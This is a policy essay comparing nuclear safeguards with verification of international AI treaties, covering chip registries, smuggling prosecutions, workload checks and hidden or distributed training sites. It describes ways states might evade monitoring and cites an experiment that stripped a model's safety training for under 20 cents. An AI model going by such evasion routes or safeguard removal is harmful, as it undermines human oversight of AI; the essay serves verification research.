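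Automation also makes continuous monitoring possible. The PNNL panel described a planned plutonium fuel factory at Rokkasho with about 1,000 built-in neutron detectors. At night, when nothing is moving, the detectors can measure the plutonium stuck in the glove boxes. During the day, they track plutonium moving through the plant, so inspectors can check whether the pattern matches what the operator declared. One panellist thought the daytime readings probably mattered more to safeguards than the measurements of stuck plutonium.

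Inspectors check the plant's design for hidden routes out, such as pipes that could carry plutonium away. They compare the operator's drawings with the building during construction, before radiation makes parts of it inaccessible, and decide where to put their instruments. The position of a pipe matters a great deal because the plutonium becomes more concentrated during reprocessing. Early in the process, the solution may contain only 2 g of plutonium per litre, so a thief would have to remove 4,000 litres to get one significant quantity. Near the end, 30 to 40 litres would be enough.

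Inspectors can do this work only if the owner lets them see the plant. In 2004 Brazil at first kept them from seeing equipment that it had put behind walls and coverings at its Resende enrichment plant to protect commercial secrets. Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement later that year. At Rokkasho, members of the team that developed the safeguards approach said its success depended most on "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. Lyman concludes that even the best system would probably fail in a hostile state, which is where governments most need it.

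That conclusion is a little too strong, because a state that openly stopped cooperating would at least alert other governments. But Lyman is right about a state that cooperates in public and cheats quietly. The value of safeguards then depends on how likely the combined measures are to catch it, and he had seen no report claiming that the IAEA could meet its detection goals at Rokkasho. The 264 kg figure overestimates what a state could steal unnoticed because it leaves out cameras, monitors and design checks, but no equally simple calculation shows how much those measures improve the odds of detection.

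### The physical conditions

For all its weaknesses at large plants, accountancy gives inspectors a number to test and a reason to ask questions. It can do so because of the physical properties of nuclear material. Anyone proposing to count something else should check whether it meets these conditions:

- **It is conserved.** Plutonium that leaves a tank is no longer in the tank, so a theft leaves a gap. The amount also changes through radioactive decay and reactions inside a reactor, but physicists can calculate both.
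- **It is scarce.** Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, and few plants can separate it or enrich uranium. Inspectors can concentrate on those plants.
- **It is slow to make and to use.** Making plutonium takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and turning diverted material into bomb parts can take anything from a week to a year.
- **It is detectable, even in traces.** Inspectors can measure its radiation through a closed container. Tiny particles can reveal past work with it, which also helps in the search for undeclared sites.
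- **A known amount matters.** Specialists argue about whether that amount is 8 kg of plutonium or 1 kg, but physics sets a minimum below which nobody can make a bomb.

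## Choose what to count in AI: chips as the substitute for plutonium

OpenAI's founders wanted someone to track compute and energy use. Most later designs track AI chips instead of energy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has too many other uses. Chips could stand in for plutonium if inspectors could keep track of them and if their locations revealed enough about how their owners use them.

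### The excludable-input objection

Horowitz and Kahn doubt that chips can substitute for plutonium. They call an input excludable if whoever controls it can keep others from getting it. Plutonium and enriched uranium qualify, and in their view AI has no equivalent. Compute comes closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite tight controls. The lead of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up, which export controls strengthen. Better algorithms also get more out of the same chips. Using ever more compute may stop producing breakthroughs, a fear they attribute to Ilya Sutskever, one of the three founders who signed OpenAI's proposal.

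They describe the nuclear regime as an "export cartel", which works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. If freely available models that are a little behind the best are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states have less reason to stockpile controlled chips. A regime based on those chips would then miss most of the AI that matters.

Belfield had already argued the opposite in 2024, on the grounds that the largest training runs need huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. He compares the chip industry with the goods on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear export rules. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He thinks a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is possible by 2030. It would need 5 gigawatts of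 power, hundreds of billions of dollars and the computing power of tens of millions of H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. Backovsky and Bryson answer the complaint that AI is intangible by noting that "digital technology is physical". Computation takes time, space and energy, and the buildings where it happens need guarding much as nuclear plants do.

Belfield is right about the largest training runs of any given year, and Horowitz and Kahn are right that much useful AI needs far less computing power. Their objection weakens the case for an export ban more than the case for inspections, because a ban has to keep chips away from outsiders, while inspectors only have to know where the chips are. The IAEA accounts for nuclear material even in countries that enrich their own uranium, such as Brazil. A strong Chinese chip industry would undermine Belfield's chip treaty, but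 inspectors could still count Chinese chips if China joined and let them into its factories.

### Suppliers and smugglers in 2026

The chip supply chain is still very concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect this to change in the next few years.

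Chip design is somewhat more spread out. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents, which convert each chip's peak speed into a number of H100s. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, or 65.5% of the total, and Google shipped 976,000. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier on the list, shipped 132,000, about 3%. A register that listed only Nvidia chips would therefore miss about a third of new computing power, most of it Google's. *AI chips*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, reports that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

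China has not caught up in quantity. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. So the concentration that Horowitz and Kahn call temporary has lasted so far, but a treaty might take a decade to negotiate.

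Their point about smuggling has held up better. The main cases of 2026 are still mostly allegations:

- In March, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send American-assembled AI servers to China, using false documents and dummy servers, according to a government notice, MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.
- In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. They called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", as China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) recounts. Dent (2026), in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, observed that illegal exports were apparently continuing even though Washington had relaxed its rules.
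- US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle over $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.
- In November, a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarizes it.

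By December the US Justice Department had five such prosecutions, and the Commerce Department said that shipping advanced chips to five more countries would require a licence, with an exception for some US-headquartered firms. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes legitimate-looking companies, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods.

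These cases show that smugglers can get chips past export controls. They also suggest that the chips are hard to replace, since buyers would be unlikely to pay smugglers hundreds of millions of dollars for something they could get at home. At the usual eight chips per server, the Taiwanese case involved about 1,040 chips, a small fraction of what a large training run uses today.

### A chip ledger

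A customs officer sees a chip once, at the border. An inspector needs to know where it is for the rest of its working life. Belfield's chip registry would be a starting point. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would add checks on who buys and rents compute. Koopmanschap and Barten would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored building, and presume that any transfer outside the system is forbidden. A ledger that combined these ideas with nuclear accounting might look like this:

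| Event | What the owner reports | How inspectors check | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number, type, factory and date | Compare output with the memory and packaging the factory bought | Production of plutonium |
| Sale or transfer | Sender, receiver, date and destination | Match the two sides' reports | Shipper/receiver difference |
| Installation | Site, owner and main user | Visit the site and test a random sample | Physical inventory |
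| Repair or storage | Present location and expected return | Seal the container or ask to see the chip | Sealed material in a store |
| Scrapping | Serial number and reason | Watch the destruction | Measured waste |

Scrapping deserves as much attention as sales, because a state that wanted secret chips could report working ones as broken, just as a plutonium plant could overstate what it lost in waste. The ledger should also keep listing old chips after they stop being commercially useful. Belfield expects chips to go out of date within a few years. That is true for a company competing at the frontier, but as algorithms improve, an old chip becomes more useful for reaching any given level of AI ability.

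Chips are separate items, like the fuel assemblies at a reactor, so inspectors can count them exactly. Counting them involves almost none of the measurement error that leaves so much plutonium unaccounted for at a reprocessing plant.

Sampling also works better for chips than for fuel. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips but has replaced 1,000 of them with dummies. An inspector who tests 299 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. In the spent fuel store described earlier, the inspector had to test 78 of 100 assemblies for the same assurance, because a state needed only two for a bomb. A large training run needs many thousands of chips, so a state that diverted enough for one would leave many dummies to find. If only 100 chips had been replaced, the inspector would have to test about 2,950, or 3% of the chips.

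The test has to examine the chip, not the label. In the March case, according to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of replica servers after shipping the real ones to China. Cameras allegedly filmed them removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the replicas, which later fooled an audit by the US Department of Commerce. One inspection in the American cases involved 2,107 servers. An inspector who checked only the stickers on that many servers, at eight chips each, could miss nearly 17,000 chips.

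A better test would make the chip prove its identity. The manufacturer could build a secret key into each chip, and the inspector could send a random message that only a chip with that key can sign. The inspector could then time the chip on a calculation that a dummy could not finish. Baker and colleagues describe chip security features that include such keys, but warn that a capable state might break into them. An agency would therefore want to open and inspect some servers.

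Making the first inventory of chips would be much harder than keeping it up to date. No complete record of the world's AI chips exists. Makers do not publish exact sales for most chip types, so Epoch AI estimates them from sources such as company revenue, often with significant uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's data to count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Owners' declarations would fill in much of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think on the order of a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

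They also compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven included a registry of chip locations, but only two included measures to detect illegal chip trading. After the cases of 2026, a drafter should include such measures, because a registry filled in by honest owners doesn't cover the chips that smugglers sold.

The cost of inspecting chips is less of an obstacle. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be below or close to what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. This assumes that the rules cover only large-scale AI development in data centres and that developers can't get round them by using ordinary chips. The second assumption is doubtful because, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the best gaming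 processors are now nearly as capable as specialized AI chips.

### What a 1% error could hide

A small percentage of the world's chips can be a large number of training runs. The following is an illustration with round numbers, using the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold from the reporting rule:

1. Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This is a plausible rate for an H100, which spends part of any training run waiting for data.
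2. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.
3. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 chips.
4. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same result needs a ninth of the computation after two years, or about 3,600 chips for 90 days.

The number of chips in the world is growing too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, and Epoch's November figures show computing capacity growing 2.6 times in a year. The last two columns of the table are projections that continue both trends.

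| | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for the same result in 90 days | 32,150 | 10,720 | 3,570 |
| World stock, in H100-equivalents | 15 million | 39 million | 101 million |
| 1% of the stock | 150,000 | 390,000 | 1.01 million |
| Runs that 1% could supply at once | 4.7 | 36 | 284 |
| Plutonium in one significant quantity | 8 kg | 8 kg | 8 kg |

A ledger whose accuracy stayed the same would thus leave room for about 60 times as many hidden runs after two years. Nuclear inspectors have never had this problem, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb did not shrink while their measurements at large plants slowly improved.

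The table overstates the danger in one way. A 1% error would be spread among many owners, so one developer would have to collect, connect and power the missing chips before training anything. The efficiency figure is also an assumption. If algorithms became only twice as efficient each year, the run would still need about 8,000 chips after two years. The nearest figure from Epoch AI is for the cost of running models, not training them. At a fixed level of performance, that cost has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. The range includes the effect of cheaper hardware, and its width shows that writing any single rate of progress into a treaty would be unsafe.

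Drafters also disagree about the starting figure. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set an absolute ceiling on a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. On the assumptions above, it would take about 320 chips to reach the lowest ceiling in 90 days and about 320,000 to reach the highest. The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest, whereas Cochran and the IAEA differed by a factor of eight over the significant quantity of plutonium.

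A treaty therefore needs a procedure for changing the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts test new models regularly and lower the threshold when one matches an earlier standard of performance with less compute. This would keep a dangerous ability covered, but the agency would have to watch more and smaller sites each year. Belfield's rising threshold would keep the number of sites manageable, but a dangerous ability would no longer be covered once models could reach it with less compute.

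Baker and colleagues accept that probably nobody can enforce a fixed limit forever. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest models long enough for governments to understand them and prepare defences before others can build them too. This aim is more modest than the IAEA's, but counting chips could support it as long as building the newest models still takes a great many chips.

### Declared chips, undeclared work

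Even a perfect ledger would show only who has the chips. A nuclear inspector learns a lot from possession, since plutonium that is still in its sealed container is not in a bomb, but a chip can train a forbidden model without leaving its declared rack. The chip's user may also be someone other than its owner. Because developers rent much of the compute they need, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates who uses compute separately from who owns it.

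This problem is severe at the largest data centres. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, has held the record for size and has computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the rate assumed above, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four days. That would use 1.1% of the site's yearly capacity, and inspectors would still find every chip in place.

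Measurement error therefore becomes a problem again when inspectors account for computing time instead of chips. Chips are like fuel assemblies, but an operator can divert chip-days a little at a time, like plutonium in solution. Even if inspectors could account for New Carlisle's yearly computing with an uncertainty of 1%, by the method used for the reprocessing plant they would have a 95% chance of noticing a loss only if it reached about 8.4 million chip-days, enough for nearly three such runs.

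Chip inspectors would have one great advantage over nuclear inspectors, because a computer can keep a log every second, while a plutonium plant has to stop work for a full inventory. A daily account would clearly show a four-day run that took over the whole site. A patient cheat would instead use about 8,000 chips for a year and report that the declared jobs had taken slightly longer than they did. Inspectors would catch this only if they could work out independently how long each job should take. Baker and colleagues list that calculation among the unsolved research problems.

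### How workload checks would work

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four questions: whether declared work took place as described, whether it obeyed the rules, whether declared chips did any undeclared work, and whether anyone has a hidden cluster. The whole system is only as strong as its weakest answer, because a cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to notice. A ledger helps with hidden clusters, and workload checks address the other three questions.

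In one approach, inspectors repeat part of the computation:

1. As training proceeds, the developer saves copies of the model, the data and the code. For each copy it gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the contents without revealing them.
2. The inspectors later choose some stretches of the training run at random.
3. The developer sends the saved files for those stretches to a neutral data centre that both sides have built, inspected and guarded. The commitments confirm that nobody has changed the files.
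4. The neutral data centre repeats each stretch and checks that it leads from one saved copy to the next.
5. The inspectors add up the chip-hours that all the declared work required and subtract them from the hours available.

The last step is equivalent to closing a nuclear material balance. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), explain that the data centre would have to show that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a violation. They call this a non-trivial argument for most methods that sort workloads by outward signs. They also suggest limiting data flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips could still be used to answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would reduce how much computing inspectors had to check in detail.

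Inspectors also need evidence that the developer has not left jobs out. Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues consider several sources for it:

| Source of evidence | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips themselves | Built-in security features record and sign what the chip ran | Some leading chips have such features; new ones would take years to spread | Nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it |
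| Network taps | Separate devices record the data passing between chips | Several months at best to build and install, but unproven at scale | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment next to the chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors compare electricity use with the declared work | Still a research problem | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Staff | Whistleblowers report violations and inspectors interview employees | Could start with little preparation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

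The network tap resembles the special accounting boundary that the IAEA can draw around a secret process. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends this idea by proposing to fingerprint all data that enters or leaves a cluster, without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. The fingerprints would be raw evidence of how the owner used the chips, and inspectors would still have to check whether the owner reported that use accurately and whether it was allowed.

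### Trade secrets and readiness

Model weights and training methods are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so no developer would let a foreign inspector read them. Confidential computing, a hardware feature, offers a way round this by letting two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can see and get back only the result. An inspector might learn only whether a model passed a test. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has already tried confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

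A short answer protects both sides, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. Keeping the inspectors' test secret means the developer has to trust that it does what they claim, but revealing it would let the developer train a model to pass. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the developer limit how much information comes out while the test questions stay secret. Ambiguous results would still need human judgement, and people who investigate an anomaly learn more than an automated "pass" would reveal.

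Disclosing the location of data centres is a smaller worry. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed their civilian nuclear sites, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But his optimism depends on someone first developing secure and affordable ways to inspect the chips, so he does not treat AI as an easier case overall.

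Nobody has yet done so at the necessary scale. In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort. One of the report's contributors works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which also published the opening of Stewart's critique, though the contributors do not necessarily agree with every claim in the report. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to each problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could get round the technical checks until research makes substantial progress. In April 2026 Harack was still arguing, in the article *AI Verification*, that verification tools could make AI rules credible without exposing secrets.

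The five-year estimate is better for planning. A network tap that engineers can build in months still has to survive attacks by a state's best hackers, work with equipment from several manufacturers and satisfy governments that distrust each other. Both groups also assume serious investment in their forecasts, so the five years begin when governments start paying for the work.

A treaty need not wait for all of this. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. An AI agency could start its chip ledger first, require owners to declare their large training runs, and test workload checks at a few volunteers' data centres. Until those checks worked, the agency could confirm in its annual report on a country that the declared chips were where their owners had said, but not what the chips had trained.

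## Look for what is not declared: hidden sites, copied models and dispersed compute

Safeguards specialists call a state's declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A declaration that omits a weapons plant can therefore still be correct. Material accountancy mainly tests correctness, because inspectors cannot account for the material in a building they do not know about. An AI agency's records of declared chips, even if perfect, would likewise not reveal undeclared ones.

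### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. Inspectors came about twice a year to Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre near Baghdad, to check the fuel of its research reactors, and found it where it should have been. In buildings at the same complex that were not inspected, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium. They had also secretly separated a few grams of plutonium.

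Inspectors discovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere. They found entire plants the agency had not known about, including one that used huge magnets to separate the forms of uranium. The United States had abandoned this method after the 1940s, and few foreign analysts were looking for it. Iraq had also begun a rushed attempt to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors had been counting, but the war interrupted the attempt.

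Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. He adds that safeguards designed around declared sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although the programmes involved were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful" but make an exception for Iraq in the late 1980s.

### What the IAEA changed

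Comprehensive safeguards agreements already covered undeclared material, but inspectors lacked both information about the country beyond its declared sites and a practical right to inspect there. The IAEA introduced some new tools under its existing authority and asked states for more authority through the Additional Protocol, whose standard text its Board approved in May 1997.

Inspectors needed no new treaty to take environmental samples at declared sites. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. If a plant has declared only reactor fuel, a single particle of highly enriched uranium gives inspectors a reason to demand an explanation. In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

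A state with an Additional Protocol must also declare its uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and factories for items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to list the other buildings at Tuwaitha, and inspectors could have asked to enter them the same morning. The state may cover sensitive equipment during a visit, which is called managed access. Inspectors are not allowed to check these wider declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so they usually go where they find an inconsistency.

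About 140 states had a protocol in force at the end of 2024. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt are among the states that have long declined one. The IAEA reserves its broadest annual finding, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, for states with a protocol and a finished evaluation. For a state without a protocol, it concludes only that the declared material remained in peaceful activities.

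The agency reaches these conclusions through what it calls state evaluation. Krawec describes three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, including news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Analysts compare the streams about once a year. A database called the Open Source Information System collects new items twice a day and tags each one by country and facility, and analysts confirm or discard them by hand. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory, notes that the IAEA uses AI to sort satellite images and publications, and warns that forgers could use AI to fake them.

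Baker (2023) found no known major failure in a state that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, but his list could not include failures nobody has discovered. Rost (2026) adds in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the protocol is voluntary, so the states of most concern can refuse the most intrusive inspections.

### A hidden data centre

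The nearest AI counterpart to Tuwaitha's other buildings is a data centre, or a locked hall inside one, that a government has not declared. It would need thousands of chips, draw a great deal of power and turn nearly all of that power into heat, though it would not shed telltale particles as an enrichment plant does.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, the 32,000 chips needed to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would draw about 42 megawatts. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at around 500 worldwide, few enough for analysts to examine each one. The table lists sources of evidence that the *Mechanisms* paper and Baker and colleagues suggest, and likely ways to evade them.

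| Evidence | What it could reveal | How a state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Records of power grids and generators | A load of tens of megawatts with no declared user | Put the cluster inside a large factory or give it its own power plant |
| Satellite and infrared images | Construction work, transformers, cooling equipment and heat | Build underground or in an existing building |
| Suppliers' records | Orders for chips, switches or cooling units that no declared site received | Use front companies or domestic suppliers |
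| Building plans and visits at declared data centres | A hidden room, or more power and cooling than the declared chips need | Refuse access to part of the building on security grounds |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and foreign spies | What a suspicious building is for | Tell few people and punish leaks |

Power demand is a weaker clue to a hidden cluster than it seems. Nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a navy could run a large cluster without drawing on the grid. Heavy industry could also mask a cluster's demand. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the demand of an aluminium smelter in Bahrain at 1.6 gigawatts. A 42-megawatt cluster beside it would add less than 3% to the load.

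Electricity use also becomes a weaker clue each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as they did a year earlier. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, as the chip calculation above assumed, then after two years a developer could get the same result with less than 2 megawatts. Analysts would then have to explain the electricity use of thousands of ordinary buildings.

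In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) asked whether a state could secretly train a model on the seabed with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s. They allow 150 to 200 megawatts for the chips, servers and network. Undersea cables can carry that much power, and seawater would cool the machines. Satellites probably could not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water, and underwater microphones would do only slightly better.

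Building the site would be much more conspicuous. Microsoft's experimental capsule off Orkney, which ran from 2018 to 2020, drew 240 kilowatts, so even a 150-megawatt site would need more than 600 like it. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, the closest industrial skill, and they do so in a few well-known shipyards. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables, and commercial ships broadcast their positions.

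Repairs would also be a problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every half hour, and nobody could reach into a sealed capsule to replug a cable. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would be more likely to use an underground site or a disguised factory.

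An AI agency should therefore start looking while a site is being built. Baker and colleagues propose checking building plans for hidden rooms, as IAEA inspectors do. This would directly address the Tuwaitha problem. Krawec suggests a public database of model releases, patents and chip shipments, similar to the IAEA's. Researchers could set one up now, without a treaty or any government's consent, though its coverage would be incomplete.

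None of this overcomes official secrecy. The IAEA has no spies, so it learns about many suspect sites from national intelligence services, as Baker explains. An AI agency would depend on the same services. The United States and China watch each other closely and would have good reason to report what they saw, but a smaller country's secret site might interest neither of them, and either might choose not to report a close ally's.

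Suspicion alone also does not give inspectors access to a military base. Managed access might help, since inspectors would not need to read any screens. They could measure the power supply and check the building for rows of AI servers while the state covered everything else. An AI treaty would need to include this right of access from the start, since the IAEA obtained it only after the case of Iraq showed why it was necessary.

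### A copied model

Copying model weights leaves the original intact, so the theft does not reduce the inventory as a theft of plutonium would. If a thief copies a developer's only file of weights, the developer still has one file. The records show no additions or removals, and the material unaccounted for is zero, however many times thieves copy the file. A better instrument would not change this result, because nothing is missing.

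A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit a second takes a little over two hours. Two servers with eight H100 chips each have enough memory to hold it. An agency would be about as unlikely to find those servers as to find a particular laptop.

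Developers can slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. At one megabit a second, the same file would take 93 days to copy, which gives security staff time to notice. But a data centre that answers millions of users has to send data out much faster than that, and an employee who copied the weights onto a drive would avoid the limit.

The IAEA leaves protection against theft mostly to national governments. An AI agency could not do the same, because a government might stage a theft to give itself or an ally an undeclared copy of a model. OpenAI's founders were right to include security levels in their proposal. Inspectors could check the locks, access logs and limits on outgoing data before any theft, but they could not certify that no copy existed.

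People can obtain an open-weight model without stealing it. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs let people run compressed versions on their own computers. No single country can do much to contain files that others have already downloaded. He also cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents. Customers could adjust that commercial model but not download it, so keeping weights private does not fully solve the problem.

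Rules based on training compute mostly miss changes made to a model after it is trained. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and therefore places duties on the company that trained it. Someone who downloads such a model and removes its safeguards uses hardly any compute.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally train large models in one place because the chips have to exchange results at every step, and the network inside a data centre is thousands of times faster than a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary methods would take about 5,000 years to train a 671-billion-parameter model over household connections.

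Newer methods get round this by having the sites exchange data less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for tens or hundreds of steps, then sends the others a summary of how its copy's numbers have changed, and all the sites adopt the average. The sites can shrink these summaries by rounding the figures and leaving out the smallest changes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that fast connections between chips then matter much less, so inspectors who looked only for special networking equipment could miss a training run.

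The table compares some of the largest AI training runs carried out over the internet. The compute figures use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Participants | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 14 groups of eight chips | Chips computed 82% of the time |
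| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved participants only | Not given |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | At least 70, with up to 20 contributing at once | Chips computed 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 330 computers, mostly with consumer chips | 63% of the output per unit of compute in a data centre |

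*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these. Each participant had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed by a factor of more than 146. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

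The 94.5% figure accounts only for the time lost to communication. Training also becomes less effective as the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If the same pattern held for 10,000 sites, they would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

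Pluralis-8B raises a different difficulty for inspectors. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, divided the model into seven stages and gave each contributor only one, so no contributor ever had the whole model. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run. An inspector who visited a contributor would have found an ordinary graphics card working on a fragment of the model. However, the company behind the project ran the service that admitted contributors and another that saved the model's progress. A treaty could therefore require whoever coordinates a run to report it, wherever the chips are.

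These runs are still far below the thresholds in most proposals. Covenant-72B used about 210 times less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs used about a thousand times less compute than the largest models, but had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. It thought they were unlikely to catch up with the leading developers this decade. But a fixed threshold is easier to reach than a moving frontier. If internet runs grew twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B, one would pass 10²⁶ FLOP around the end of 2027. If they grew about fivefold a year, as they did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, one would pass it in mid-2029.

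A government that wanted to cheat would not need volunteers or household connections, because any government could link its own buildings at one gigabit a second. *DiLoCoX* (2025) demonstrated the training of a 107-billion-parameter model over a network of that speed. If a state divided a run of 10²⁶ FLOP among 100 sites and wanted to finish in 90 days, it would need about 79,000 chips, extrapolating from Epoch AI's figure for eight sites. That is about 2.5 times as many as it would need in a single data centre. Each site would have about 790 chips and draw roughly one megawatt, which would not stand out on most power grids.

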